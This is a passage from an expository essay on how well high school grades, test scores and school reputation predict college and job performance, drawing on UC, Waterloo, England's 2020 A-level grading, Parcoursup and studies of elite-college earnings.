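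There is some support for this argument. In UC's data, the SAT explained 21% of the variance among all students but only 12% to 18% within each of four income groups. At Ivy-Plus colleges, when Friedman and colleagues adjusted for background and other characteristics, the estimated effect of test scores fell by 37%, compared with 8% for GPA. But most of the effect of test scores remained, so the scores reflected much more than family background.

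The task force also found that grades had lost predictive power at UC since 2007, while test scores had gained it. UC's analysts linked the change partly to UC enrolling fewer students with low grades, after it raised its minimum GPA from 2.8 to 3.0 and became more competitive. The analysts also pointed to grade inflation, and to more students with high GPAs choosing subjects with strict grading, such as engineering and economics.

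### Why the results differ

Selection probably explains much of the gap between Chicago and the Ivy-Plus colleges. Elaine Allensworth told The Brown Daily Herald (*SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools*, 2024) that her study covered a general population of high school students, before colleges had selected them. That description is slightly too strong, since everyone in the sample had entered a four-year college, but their grades still varied far more than those of Ivy-Plus students. The Ivy-Plus figure of 4.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If applicants' GPAs were twice as spread out as those of enrolled students, correcting for the narrower range would raise the correlation to about 0.41, close to the uncorrected 0.40 at UC. The factor of two is only an illustration. Test scores have a restricted range too, so a full correction would raise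 the figures for both grades and test scores.

How well high school grades predict college results also depends on which result is measured. Graduating takes years of attendance and persistence, which high school grades partly measure. First-year grades depend more on what a student already knows, especially in mathematics and science. Nearly all students at Ivy-Plus colleges graduate, so a study of graduation there would have little variation to explain.

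The Chicago students also left high school earlier, by 2009, before much of the recent grade inflation, while many of the Ivy-Plus students left during or after the pandemic. Friedman and colleagues suggest that inflation may have reduced the value of grades most among top students, whose averages are near the 4.0 limit. The Chicago result is therefore good evidence that grades can predict graduation across a broad range of students, but weaker support for using them to choose between a 3.8 and a 3.9 at a college that rejects most of its applicants.

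### Mathematics at UC San Diego

The University of California (UC) stopped considering SAT and ACT scores starting with students entering in 2021. By 2025, about one in eight new students at UC San Diego had mathematics skills below high school level, and about one in twelve had skills below middle school level. The number below high school level had grown nearly thirtyfold in five years.

Students' high school transcripts gave little indication of weak mathematics skills. Of the students who tested below middle school level in autumn 2024, 94% had gone beyond the minimum high school mathematics requirement, and 42% had completed precalculus or calculus. More than a quarter of the students in Math 2, the university's lowest remedial course, had straight As in high school mathematics. Across all placement levels, the correlation between mathematics grades and placement was only about 0.25.

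Range restriction also lowers that correlation, because UC San Diego selects heavily on grades and its best-prepared applicants often choose Berkeley or UCLA instead. If applicants' mathematics grades were 1.5 times as spread out as those of enrolled students, the correlation would rise to about 0.36, which is still modest.

The end of testing does not explain the whole increase. The pandemic disrupted mathematics teaching, and in 2022 UC San Diego doubled its enrolment from high schools with many low-income students, English learners or foster children, whose students had fallen furthest behind. Other UC campuses reported that the number of students not ready for precalculus had doubled or tripled. Earlier counts may also have missed some weak students. Before 2021 many students qualified for a mathematics course with SAT or ACT scores, and the workgroup thinks that far fewer had to take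 the placement exam. Even when UC required scores, San Diego did not rely on them heavily in admissions.

Still, the placements predict how students do in calculus. Among students who started in Math 2 between 2017 and 2023, 24% later got a D or F in the first course of the easier calculus sequence, or withdrew from it. The rate was about 10% for students who placed directly into that course.

For the 2025 class, the admissions office calculated a GPA from mathematics courses alone and used it to turn away several hundred applicants to majors that require calculus. The number of students who needed remedial mathematics did not fall. The workgroup has since proposed a "Math Index", a statistical model that estimates each applicant's chance of needing remedial work. It uses grades in the basic courses, the number and type of later courses, how recently the student took mathematics, overall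 GPA and the high school attended.

The index will also have missing outcomes, because the university will never learn how rejected applicants would have done. The workgroup suggested measuring the resulting error by admitting a small random sample of students without using the index. University rules allow such an experiment for up to 2% of admitted students.

### How much weight grades can carry without test scores

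The San Diego findings revived the argument over testing across UC. In May 2026, UC faculty members wrote an open letter arguing that GPAs and application essays no longer provide enough reliable information about academic preparation in an age of AI, according to the Daily Bruin (2026). The letter also cited Berkeley, where at least 20% of first-semester calculus students who took a diagnostic exam between 2021 and 2023 showed deficits, according to the Miami Herald. In August, a letter on a California State Senate (2026) website called for UC's governing board, the regents, to bring back the SAT or ACT as soon as possible.

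Supporters of testing also argue that scores can help disadvantaged students. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine found that high-achieving first-generation applicants could raise their chances of admission by a factor of 2.4 by reporting their scores, because elite colleges read scores in the context of an applicant's background. When reporting is optional, some of these applicants withhold scores that would have helped them. Carla might well withhold her 1310 if she compared it only with the scores of students at a famous college.

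Opponents reply that colleges can rely on grades more than this suggests. Rothstein cited a study by the economist Zachary Bleemer of students with high grades and low SAT scores whom UC admitted because they ranked near the top of their high schools. They were more likely to graduate, and earned more early in their careers, than similar students who just missed the cut-off. The study shows that admission helped these students, but it does not show that they did as well as classmates with higher scores. Klasik reports that test-optional colleges have, on average, enrolled more low-income students and more students from racial minorities.

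Tests other than the SAT can also provide better information. California already tests public high school students in 11th grade. PACE (2019), a research centre on California education policy, found that this test predicted first-year grades and whether students returned for a second year as well as the SAT did, at UC and in the larger California State University system.

Student results since UC dropped the tests vary with the measure used. UCLA's retention and graduation rates have risen, administrators told the regents in September, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC Regents discuss standardized testing amid calls to reinstate requirements* (2026). Two months later, researchers told the regents that UCLA and Berkeley had admitted more diverse applicants but that students were less ready for college, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements,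 diversity* (2026). Graduation rates can rise while readiness falls because a student who arrives unprepared for calculus can change majors and still graduate on time. Graduation rates also depend on tutoring, financial aid and how strictly professors grade.

None of this evidence supports ranking applicants by small differences in GPA. Even if a language model correctly extracts GPAs of 3.84 and 3.79, the difference is almost no help in predicting which student will do better. At a selective college without test scores, a long record of good grades in hard courses is still useful evidence of persistence, but much weaker evidence that a student is ready for calculus.

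In July 2026, the University of California (UC) faculty admissions board suspended a planned review of testing to revise its timetable, Higher Ed Dive reported. Faculty leaders then set a new deadline of 12 February 2027 for the board's recommendations, according to *Academic Council Charges on Standardized Testing and the A–G Framework* (Palazoglu and Scott, 2026). UC will make no change before the academic year ends in June 2027, according to its *Undergraduate admissions policies* page. If Carla applied to UC for autumn 2027, her readers would see her 3.8 grade average but could not consider her test score of 1310.

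## What the rank of a school adds to the grade

Without a test score, a reader interpreting Carla's 3.8 has to rely more on what they know about Tarrow Creek High School. Colleges use a school's identity in three ways. Some count a famous name in the applicant's favour (prestige). Some raise or lower an applicant's grades based on how the school's past students did at college (adjustment). Others compare the applicant's record with what the school offered (context).

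These uses can lead to opposite conclusions. Students at Tarrow Creek average 1080 on the SAT, so a reader who goes by prestige will think less of Carla's 3.8. A college that adjusts grades will probably lower hers too, if past students from schools like Tarrow Creek did worse at college than expected from their grades. But in contextual review, a reader judges an applicant's record against the opportunities at their school and in their neighbourhood. That reader may think more of Carla, because she did well at a school where few students do.

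### Waterloo's adjustment factors

The engineering faculty at the University of Waterloo in Ontario developed its system of adjusting grades more than four decades ago, according to the Toronto Star's *Adjusted for inflation?*. The faculty compares the marks that students brought from high school with their marks at the end of first year, and calls the average drop the adjustment factor. A Waterloo engineering professor, Anderson (2015), in *Admissions 2016*, explained how the faculty used it:

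admission score = average in required courses + points for activities and experience − adjustment factor

A typical factor was about 15, so the faculty expected a student with 90% in high school to average 75% in first-year engineering.

For most Ontario applicants, the faculty uses the provincial average as the adjustment factor. It calculates a separate figure for any Ontario school that has sent it more than 10 students in six years, leaving out outliers such as dropouts. If the difference between that figure and the provincial average is statistically significant, the school gets its own factor. In 2022, 62 schools had one. The table shows how the 2022 factors changed an average of 94%.

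| School | Adjustment factor | 94% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Don Mills Collegiate | 9.9 | 84.1 |
| Most Ontario schools | 14.4 | 79.6 |
| Upper Canada College | 19.4 | 74.6 |
| Ancaster High | 21.4 | 72.6 |

The University of Waterloo's *Admissions frequently asked questions* describes the adjustment as "only a small part" of the decision, with less influence than academic performance, the applicant's information form and an online interview. That is true for most Ontario applicants, who all lose the same 14.4 points and so keep their order, but it is harder to accept for schools at the ends of the list. The 2022 factors put an applicant from Don Mills 11.5 points ahead of one from Ancaster with the same grades. At the time, the form was worth up to 5.1 points and the interview up to 5, so an Ancaster applicant with full marks on both would still have scored lower than a Don Mills applicant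 with the same grades and zero on both. Anderson put the usual effect at about five points in either direction, which is still a lot in a faculty where nearly two-thirds of one entering class had averages of 95% or more.

The 2022 list also shows that a prestigious school does not always get a favorable adjustment. Waterloo took five more points off the averages of students from Upper Canada College, one of the best-known private schools in the country, than off those of most Ontario applicants.

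The school objected that the sample was small and that the pandemic had distorted it. Small samples are a problem for this method. If first-year marks among students from one school have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for 11 students has a standard error of 10/√11, or about 3 points, compared with 1 point for 100 students. The statistical test screens out many chance differences, but the schools that pass it will include some whose students happened to get low marks for a few years. The factors for schools that pass will therefore tend to be too extreme.

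Statisticians often deal with this by "shrinking" each school's figure towards the overall average:

school's factor = 14.4 + *n* / (*n* + *k*) × (measured drop − 14.4)

Here *n* is the number of past students, and *k* is the variance among students within a school divided by the variance in the true drop between schools. If the standard deviations are 10 within a school and 3 between schools, *k* is about 11. A school with a measured drop of 21.4 would get a factor of 17.9 if it had sent 11 students and 20.7 if it had sent 100.

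A school that appears on the list for several years gives stronger evidence than one that appears once, but the yearly figures may overlap. King's Christian Collegiate had a factor seven to nine points above average in each of seven years. If each year's figure covers six years of students, consecutive lists mostly count the same students. The figures may also rest on few students, since the school said Waterloo had accepted only 14 of its students since 2015.

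The factor also doesn't explain why marks fall. Bill Bishop, the faculty's director of admissions, told the Toronto Star that Waterloo had not examined the causes, and that workload and financial pressure affect how students do. The cause matters for fairness, even if it may not matter for predicting first-year marks. If a school's graduates struggled because they had to work in the evenings, the faculty would take points off later applicants from that school, even those who don't need a job.

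A faculty with such strong applicants might have high retention even without the factor, so the high retention Bishop pointed to does not prove that the factor works. A better test would be to predict new students' first-year marks with and without the factor and compare the errors.

For years applicants could not check any of this. Waterloo refused a reporter's request for the list, citing personal privacy, and released it only after the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario ruled against the university in *Order PO-3859* (2018). The University of Toronto's engineering science programme, McMaster's health sciences programme and Western's business school told the Toronto Star that they don't use a tool to tell high schools apart.

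### England's 2020 exam grades

England used schools' past results more drastically in 2020. Most English university offers depend on A-levels, national exams that pupils take at about 18. The government cancelled the exams that year because of the pandemic. *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a study by the exams regulator Ofqual, describes the replacement. For every subject, schools sent in the grade they expected each pupil to get and ranked pupils with the same expected grade. Exam boards then calculated grades from the rankings, the school's past results and the earlier attainment of its current pupils. Ofqual wanted to keep national results in line with previous years and to hold all schools to one standard.

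*The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a diagram from the exam board Pearson, sets out the steps. The board started with the distribution of grades that a school's pupils had earned from 2017 to 2019. It adjusted that distribution if the 2020 pupils had stronger or weaker earlier results than their predecessors. Then it placed the 2020 pupils into the distribution in rank order.

Suppose 60 pupils at a school had taken chemistry in those three years, and earned 3 As, 15 Bs, 24 Cs and 18 Ds. If the 20 pupils in the 2020 class had similar earlier attainment, the model would award 1 A, 5 Bs, 8 Cs and 6 Ds. The pupil ranked first would get the A, even if that pupil was the best chemist the school had ever taught and the teacher expected an A* (the highest grade). For very small classes, the boards relied instead on teachers' expected grades, which tended to help private schools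 because they teach more of their subjects in small groups.

Waterloo subtracts the same number from everyone at a school, so a student with 98% stays four points ahead of a classmate with 94%. The English model kept only the order of the pupils, and past results largely determined which grades the school had to give. Before results day, much of the public concern was about the pupils this would hurt, "extremely able students" at schools with more average intakes, according to Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*.

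Ofqual said in a fact sheet that the model would also ignore any upward or downward trend in a school's results, because few schools had improved or declined steadily enough over three years for a trend to predict 2020 results. This was a reasonable statistical decision and probably made the grades more accurate on average, but pupils at a school that had improved got grades based on the work of earlier, weaker year groups.

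The boards issued the A-level grades on 13 August. Four days later the authorities announced that every pupil would receive the higher of the calculated grade and the teacher's grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). This helped the outliers, but it could only raise results, which the model was meant to prevent.

### France's argument over the lycée

In France, the dispute is about whether selectors should know the school's name at all. Students apply through a national platform, Parcoursup, and a committee at each university or other programme ranks its applicants. The platform hides applicants' names and addresses from most committees but shows each applicant's lycée (upper secondary school).

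*Un premier bilan de l'accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2020), a report by France's national audit office, estimated how much committees used an applicant's lycée (high school) in their rankings. The ministry's ranking spreadsheet had no setting for the lycée, but committees could add one afterwards, so the auditors trained a statistical model on the rankings themselves, using 56 pieces of information about each applicant. The lycée accounted for more than 1% of the 2019 ranking in about 20% of the degrees they examined, which were 191 of the most oversubscribed university degrees that cannot reject applicants outright.

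The auditors also examined four of the most sought-after programmes in the Paris region, two in law and two preparatory classes in mathematics and physics. In three of them, the lycée had a weight of 5% to 10%. Grades and school reports had a weight of 60% to 90%. These are estimates, and the model reproduced the law rankings much better than those of the preparatory classes. Even a weight of 5% could decide who gets a place when thousands of applicants have similar marks.

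Committees had different reasons for considering an applicant's lycée, and some relied on its reputation. The president of Paris 5 university said that some of its rankings took account of the lycée so that applicants from certain Paris schools with a reputation for severe marking would not be disadvantaged. This adjusted for differences in marking, but it was based on the schools' reputations rather than on data.

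The auditors compared pupils' marks from their own teachers with their marks in the national exam, the baccalauréat, and found that a lycée's reputation was not a good guide to how harshly it marked. Of two Paris lycées with many pupils who had top honours, one marked 1.2 points (out of 20) more harshly than the average lycée and the other marked slightly generously. Among lycées where no pupils had top honours, some marked 1.8 points too generously and others a point too harshly.

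They proposed that Parcoursup hide the school's name and give committees the marking gap instead. An applicant with 14 from the harsh Paris lycée would then count as having about 15.2, and one with 14 from the most generous of the weaker lycées as having about 12.2. The correction doesn't depend on how famous the school is, and it compares the school's marks with an exam that all its pupils take, whereas Waterloo has results only for the few students it admitted.

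The Défenseur des droits (2019), France's rights ombudsman, objected on legal grounds, saying that committees must never use the lycée, even as a minor factor, to reject applicants from schools they consider less prestigious. French law forbids discrimination in education by place of residence, and most pupils attend the lycée assigned to their address, so a preference for certain lycées can favour certain neighbourhoods. One Paris university admitted to the ombudsman that committees had given an advantage to every Paris lycée, and said they had misunderstood the rules about applicants from outside the area.

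The ministry defends showing the school's name because it can also help disadvantaged pupils. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, it said that some programmes wanted to take account of pupils from schools in the *cordées de la réussite*, partnerships that encourage pupils from poorer backgrounds to aim higher. A committee can't give those pupils extra points if it doesn't know which school they attend. The school's name has therefore served all three purposes in France, and an applicant can't tell which one a committee had in mind.

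A parliamentary report of February 2026 for the Assemblée nationale sided with the parents' federations and teachers' organisations that wanted the school's name removed from applications. It also called for a common marking scheme, and the two proposals depend on each other. Exams in pupils' specialist subjects now take place in June, too late for Parcoursup, so admissions committees rely mainly on teachers' marks. If marking still varies and committees can't see the school's name, they won't be able to correct for strict marking, and pupils at strict lycées will lose out. The platform's ethics committee had made the same point and supported anonymity only once marking was more uniform. Its latest report, *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (Roussel, Blaise and colleagues, 2026), recommended standardised coursework assessment, modelled on the vocational baccalauréat, to make marks comparable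 between schools.

### Landscape and contextual review

In the United States, the College Board's Landscape tool, introduced under that name in 2019, gave admissions officers the same set of facts about every applicant's high school and neighbourhood. These included the size of the final-year class, the school's average SAT scores, its AP results and the share of pupils who qualified for free or reduced-price school meals. Landscape also provided indicators on a scale from 1 to 100, based on figures such as typical family income and education in the area. An officer could use it to judge Carla's 1310 against her school's average, as Dartmouth's readers do, but it did not change anyone's SAT score.

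Zachary Mabel and colleagues, several of them College Board researchers, published a study in 2022 of 43 colleges that adopted the tool. In the year a college adopted it, applicants from the most disadvantaged schools and neighbourhoods became about five percentage points more likely to be admitted, relative to other applicants. On average, there was no matching change in who enrolled. This suggests that context can alter admissions decisions, though an offer doesn't help students who can't afford to accept it.

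Landscape's figures described an applicant's schoolmates and neighbours, so a surgeon's daughter at Tarrow Creek would appear to have had the same disadvantages as Carla. A college could correct for this if it had information about the applicant's own family.

The College Board withdrew Landscape in September 2025, citing changing federal and state policy on how colleges use demographic and geographic information in admissions. Colleges can still review applicants in context, but they have to collect the facts from school profiles and public data. Rural schools are among those more likely to send no profile, so the change probably matters most for applicants like Carla.

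### Does a school's rank predict results once grades are known?

Graduates of high-ranking schools tend to do well at college, but they also tend to arrive with good grades. For a college that already has the grades, the useful question is whether the school adds anything. Researchers usually estimate something like

college result = *a* + *b* × grade + *c* × school rank

with a larger number for a higher-ranking school. If *c* is positive, a 3.8 from a high-ranking school predicts better results than a 3.8 from a low-ranking one. If *c* is negative, it predicts worse results.

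American studies mostly point to a positive *c*. The differences that Allensworth and Clark found between Chicago high schools are one example. A broader one comes from Texas, where a 1997 law guaranteed a place at the state's public universities to students in the top tenth of their class at any Texas high school, so the University of Texas at Austin began to enrol students from many more schools. In a 2015 study of the university's records, Sandra Black and colleagues found that the characteristics of students' high schools still affected their college performance, with little sign that the effect faded over time.

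British studies of state and private schools suggest the opposite. In 2014, England's higher education funding council reported that students from state schools tended to get better degrees than students from private schools with the same A-level grades. The economist Claire Crawford found that year that, among students with similar backgrounds and grades, those from private, selective or high-performing schools were more likely to drop out and less likely to get a first or upper second, the two highest classes of degree.

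Much of the contradiction probably comes from who awards the grades. Outside examiners mark A-levels to a national standard. Good teaching and practice for the exam can raise a pupil's mark, and some of that help stops when school does. Teachers award a GPA, and a strict school can hold it down. Roughly,

A-level mark = readiness + help from the school

GPA = readiness − strictness of the school

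If two pupils have the same A-level marks, the one who had less help is probably readier for university, but if they have the same GPA, the one from the stricter school is probably readier. High-ranking schools often give more help and also set a higher standard, so attending one can be a reason to give an exam mark less weight and a GPA more.

So a college can't use the British result to justify favouring a 3.8 from a weak American school. It also can't assume that a famous school grades strictly. Ontario's high school marks come from teachers, as American grades do. On Waterloo's lists for 2016 to 2018, four of the five private schools had larger drops in marks than the average Ontario school.

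Studies of policies that admit students by class rank also show who benefits from a place, which *c* does not measure. Bleemer found that such a policy in California helped the students it admitted. In Texas, Black, Jeffrey Denning and Jesse Rothstein found that students who gained access to the Austin campus through the law became more likely to finish college, and that those who lost access did not do measurably worse. An applicant from a weak school could have lower expected grades than one from a strong school and still gain more from attending.

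In graduate admission, the corresponding question is whether a 3.8 from a selective undergraduate college is worth more than a 3.8 from another college. A 2019 study by Casey Miller and colleagues covered about one in eight of the American physics PhD students who started between 2000 and 2010. In every analysis, undergraduate GPA was associated with finishing the degree and scores on the physics subject test were not. These findings concern grades and tests, so they give a department no basis for adding points for the name of the college.

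### Two applicants with a 3.8

Suppose a college has one place left and two applicants, each with an unweighted GPA of 3.8. Carla took three of the four AP courses at Tarrow Creek. Owen Marsh took seven of the 24 at Ashby Hall, a private school that selects its pupils. Owen and Ashby Hall are invented.

A reader who relies on prestige will choose Owen. To justify that, the college would need records showing that students from well-known schools did better than others with the same grades, courses and test scores. But with those records, it could use the measured difference for each school and wouldn't need to consider prestige.

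With adjustment, how Owen and Carla compare depends on the grades of earlier students. Suppose first-year grades at this college are on average 0.4 points lower than high school GPAs. Among 80 past students from Ashby Hall, the average drop was 0.3, so the college predicts that Owen will get 3.5. Only two students have come from Tarrow Creek, too few to estimate a separate drop, so the college applies the overall average to Carla and predicts 3.4. If the drop for Ashby Hall's students had been 0.5, Owen's prediction would be 3.3, lower than Carla's.

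The Ashby Hall figure is fairly reliable. If first-year grades have a standard deviation of 0.47, as at the Ivy-Plus colleges, the average for 80 students has a standard error of about 0.05. Carla's 0.4 is less reliable because it comes almost entirely from students at other schools. The college could improve it by using the results of students from small rural schools, if enough have enrolled. It should also check that the adjusted predictions are more accurate than the unadjusted ones for students whose results weren't used to calculate them.

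A reader who considers context will see that Carla took nearly every advanced course open to her, while Owen took fewer than a third of those open to him. This favours Carla, who made more of what was available. It doesn't show that she is better prepared, and in physics she almost certainly isn't, since Tarrow Creek had no physics teacher for two years. The college needs an accurate profile of each school to make this comparison. To claim that students like Carla catch up, it also needs the college results of earlier students who arrived with similarly few advanced courses. It could instead favour her because it values what people achieve with limited opportunities, but that is a judgement about the purpose of admission, which no prediction can prove right or wrong.

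A language model making this decision could adjust for past results only if the prompt included the college's records. Without those records and the two school profiles, it would have little besides Ashby Hall's reputation to distinguish the applicants.

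## Whether grades and school prestige predict success at work

Graduates of famous colleges often have better careers, and a reader who preferred Owen might cite this rather than first-year grades. Fewer than one American in 200 attends an Ivy-Plus college, but those twelve colleges account for more than 10% of Fortune 500 chief executives and a quarter of U.S. senators, according to *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023). Whether this is a reason to favour an applicant depends on what counts as a better career and how much of it the college itself caused.

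Nearly all the research is about college grades and college prestige, so it applies more directly to hiring and graduate admission than to undergraduate admission.

### Four meanings of success at work

Researchers have measured success at work by whether people get hired, how much they earn, how well supervisors rate their work, and whether they reach an elite position, such as a partnership in a large law firm or an income in the top 1%.

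Of the measures of success at work, being hired is the easiest to mistake for ability. If recruiters interview applicants because of the college on their résumés, graduates of that college will get more jobs whether or not they do the work better. In a review of *Pedigree*, Lauren Rivera's book on hiring at elite professional firms, Young (2022) compared the firms to makers of luxury handbags. On this account, clients pay high fees for first-year lawyers mainly for the prestige of their degrees rather than their brilliance at legal theory.

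A preference for prestigious degrees can also raise pay. Suppose two applicants to a consulting firm would do equally good work, but clients will pay $20 an hour more for the one who went to a famous college. The firm has a sound business reason to hire her first and pay her more. A researcher who looked only at hiring and pay would wrongly conclude that her college produces better consultants.

Pay also depends on which careers people choose. Among Ivy-Plus students, those from high-income families are more likely to reach the top 1% of earners, but no more likely to attend an elite graduate school. Chetty and colleagues attribute at least part of the earnings difference to career choice, since these students more often go into finance, consulting or technology and less often into public-sector or non-profit work. A college that selected applicants by predicted income would therefore tend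 to favour applicants from rich families, and would rank future teachers low.

Supervisors' ratings come closer to measuring job performance, but a supervisor usually knows where an employee studied and may expect more of some graduates than of others.

A measure can also predict one outcome but not another. According to Marginal Revolution's *Does graduate school performance predict job placement?* (2007), Susan Athey and four other economists found that the admissions committee's ratings of economics PhD students predicted their first-year grades and whether they completed the degree, but not the jobs they got afterwards. First-year grades did predict those jobs.

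### College grades and job performance

Psychologists have used meta-analyses to average the results of many studies comparing employees' grades with their job performance. In *Meta-Analyzing the Relationship Between Grades and Job-Performance*, Roth and colleagues (1996) found an observed correlation of 0.16, which explains less than 3% of the variance in performance. Correcting for flaws in the underlying studies raised the correlation to the 0.30s, which explains roughly 9% to 15%. The case for using grades in hiring therefore depends a good deal on these corrections.

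Such corrections usually address two problems. First, supervisors' ratings are imprecise, which weakens any correlation with them. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at 0.6, for example, a correlation of 0.16 becomes 0.16 / √0.6, or about 0.21. Second, range restriction affects employers' records as well as colleges'. If applicants' grades were 1.67 times as spread out as those of the people hired, the correction formula used earlier for college grades would raise the correlation from 0.21 to 0.33.

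Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that psychologists have often made the second correction far too large. The correction requires the spread of scores among all applicants, which few studies report. Those that do are studies of applicants, and in some of them the employer hired directly on the score. Hiring the top half of applicants by test score cuts the spread of scores to 0.60 of the original, which gives a correction factor of 1.67. Meta-analysts then applied one correction to every study, including those in which employers hired people on some other basis, such as an interview, and researchers tested them later. If interview and test scores correlate at 0.50 or less, hiring by interview usually leaves at least 0.90 of the original spread in test scores, so the correction should generally be less than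 10%.

Multiplying the 0.21 in the example by 1.1 raises it only to 0.23. When Sackett and colleagues recalculated the published estimates for various hiring methods, the average correlations fell by 0.10 to 0.20.

The argument is strongest for tests that employers did not use when they hired. But employers can see grades on a résumé, and some set a minimum GPA, so grades may need a larger correction than most tests do. The criticism is a good reason to doubt a figure in the 0.30s for grades, but it does not establish what the correct figure is.

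A newer study, *Making the grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2024), combined 114 samples and found a lower correlation between grades and job performance, 0.21 after correcting for error in the performance measures. If grades and performance both follow a normal distribution, about 57 of every 100 employees with above-average grades also perform above average, compared with 50 if grades were unrelated to performance. With the older estimate of 0.33, the number would be 61, so an employer who expected above-average performance from these employees would still be wrong about 39 of every 100.

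The relationship between grades and job performance varied widely across settings, with the middle 80% of estimates ranging from 0.04 to 0.37. Grades predicted best when the coursework resembled the job. Correlations were in the 0.30s and 0.40s for courses in the relevant major and for practicum classes, which assess students on what they will later do at work. Grades also predicted better when all the applicants came from one university or one major, probably because a 3.8 then meant much the same thing for everyone. Official records predicted better than self-reported grades. The correlation between grades and performance in job training was 0.34, though this estimate came from only eight samples.

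The correlation between grades and job performance appears to fade with time. Roth and colleagues found that the number of years between graduation and the performance rating was one of the two factors that most affected the correlation. *It's Time to Redefine the Best and the Brightest*, from IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, quotes Laszlo Bock, a former head of personnel at Google, who said the company's data showed no correlation except a slight one for brand-new graduates. It also quotes the psychologist Adam Grant, who called the correlation modest in the first year after college and trivial within a few years. Google hires from an unusually strong pool, so range restriction may explain part of Bock's result. But grades plausibly matter less once people have had a few years to learn the job.

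### University rank and measured performance

The management researcher Vas Taras and colleagues avoided the problems with hiring and pay by measuring work directly. They followed 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries, according to *Workers From Elite Schools Perform Better, But Only Slightly* (2020), from NYSSCPA, a New York accountants' society. The students spent two months working in international online teams on real consulting projects for companies. The researchers tracked the quality of the students' output and skills such as leadership and cooperation.

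Students from higher-ranked universities did slightly better, but only on some measures. In an article published by the NZ Herald, the researchers reported that overall performance improved by 1.9% for every 1,000 places higher in the Webometrics world ranking, after adjusting for age, gender and year of study. If that rate is constant, a student from the university ranked 50th would do less than 1% better than one from the university ranked 500th. A gap of 10,000 places would correspond to about 19%, but few employers or graduate programmes choose between applicants from universities that far apart.

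The adjustments did not include the students' grades or test scores, so some of the 1.9% may come from differences that a recruiter could already see in the rest of the application. In that case, the university's name adds even less information.

*Academic pedigree diversity and global virtual team dynamics and performance* (Pissaris, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined 490 student teams and found that mixing students from universities of different standing led the teams to split into subgroups. A student's results may therefore have depended partly on teammates, and a student from an obscure university could perform worse because of how the team divided. The students were also working on a short project, and no supervisor had known them for years.

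### Law school grades and law school rank

American law schools allow a more direct comparison of grades and prestige. *The Secret of My Success* (Sander and Bambauer, 2012) used several large data sets to compare the effects of social class, law school prestige and law school grades on lawyers' earnings and on which associates at big firms became partners. A draft of the paper, quoted in UC Davis School of Law's *Elitism and Education (Part I)*, concluded that grades were the most important predictor of career success and "decisively more important" than how elite the school was. A student might be better off at the top of the class at a good school than in the middle of the class at a top one.

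The partnership result has a selection problem. Large firms tend to hire many graduates of the most prestigious law schools but only the best students from others. Associates from little-known schools have therefore usually had to be exceptional to get the job, and may do as well as colleagues from famous schools for that reason. This would make a school's rank look less useful among a firm's associates than it is among all law graduates. Firms also set pay and choose partners, so neither earnings nor partnership directly measures the quality of legal work.

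Studies of lawyers differ on whether family background affects careers. Sander and Bambauer found that it strongly affected who went to law school but had little or no discernible effect on careers afterwards. *The Financial Rewards of Elite Status in the Legal Profession* (2018), an article in Law & Social Inquiry, found that lawyers with more inherited cultural capital, roughly the tastes, manners and knowledge that children acquire from privileged parents, earned more from the start of their careers, and that the gap persisted. The two results may be compatible, because the 2018 article traces the early gap to what lawyers bring with them when they start. If that includes better law schools and grades, background could affect pay through those credentials but make little difference among lawyers with the same school and grades.

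### Students who turned down a more selective college

Graduates of selective colleges earn more on average, but they also had more advantages at 18. To estimate how much the college itself adds to earnings, researchers need to compare equally promising students who went to different colleges.

The economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger used students' applications to find similar students who attended different colleges. Students decide where to apply based partly on things they know about their own ambition and ability that a transcript doesn't record. Admissions officers also see essays and letters that researchers usually don't. Two students who applied to the same colleges and got into the same ones are therefore probably alike in many ways that researchers can't observe directly, even if one chose the most selective college on the list and the other chose a state university.

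One version of the method uses only the applications. It estimates, roughly,

log earnings = *a* + *b* × average SAT score at the college attended + *c* × student's own grades and SAT score + *d* × average SAT score at the colleges applied to

Dale and Krueger (2011), in *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career*, found a sizeable earnings gain from attending a more selective college when they did not account for where students had applied. When they did, the gain was generally indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the kind of student who applies to selective colleges. Dale and Krueger (2014), in *Estimating the Effects of College Characteristics over the Career*, reported the same pattern for students who entered college in 1976, whose earnings they followed until 2007, and for a later group who entered in 1989.

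There were exceptions. The estimated gain remained large for Black and Hispanic students and for students whose parents had less education.

The method could understate the benefit if the students who turn down a selective college are those who expect to do well anywhere. A college's average SAT score may also be a poor measure of how much it helps its students. Chetty and colleagues point out that average scores are only weakly related to later earnings among highly selective colleges, so colleges could differ in their effects even if *b* is zero.

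### Applicants on the waitlist

Chetty and colleagues linked tax records to admissions files and compared applicants who were admitted from an Ivy-Plus college's waitlist with those who were rejected. The colleges they studied waitlisted about 10% of applicants on average and later admitted 3.3% of those. At that stage a college is often filling gaps in its class, such as too few students from one region or a missing instrument in the orchestra. If the two groups differ only in whether they filled such a gap, the difference in their later careers shows the effect of admission.

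The researchers tested whether admission from a waitlist depended on talent by looking at what other Ivy-Plus colleges had decided about the same applicants. Applicants whom one college admitted outright had a 50% chance of admission at another, compared with less than 10% for those it rejected outright, so the colleges valued similar qualities. But applicants admitted from a waitlist were no more likely to get into another college than those left on it, which suggests that the choice between them had little to do with talent. The test could miss differences in talent if one college looked for hidden mathematical ability and another for hidden artistic ability, though the qualities the researchers could observe did not follow such a pattern.

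Children of alumni and of families in the top 1% were more likely to get off the waitlist, but the results changed little when the researchers excluded these applicants and recruited athletes.

The table gives the 2023 estimates for students who attended an Ivy-Plus college and for the same students if they had instead attended an average highly selective public flagship, such as the University of Michigan.

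| Outcome | Public flagship | Ivy-Plus college |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reach the top 1% of earners at 33 | 10.4% | 15.0% |
| Attending an elite graduate school at 28 | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| Working at a prestigious firm | 8.0% | 24.5% |

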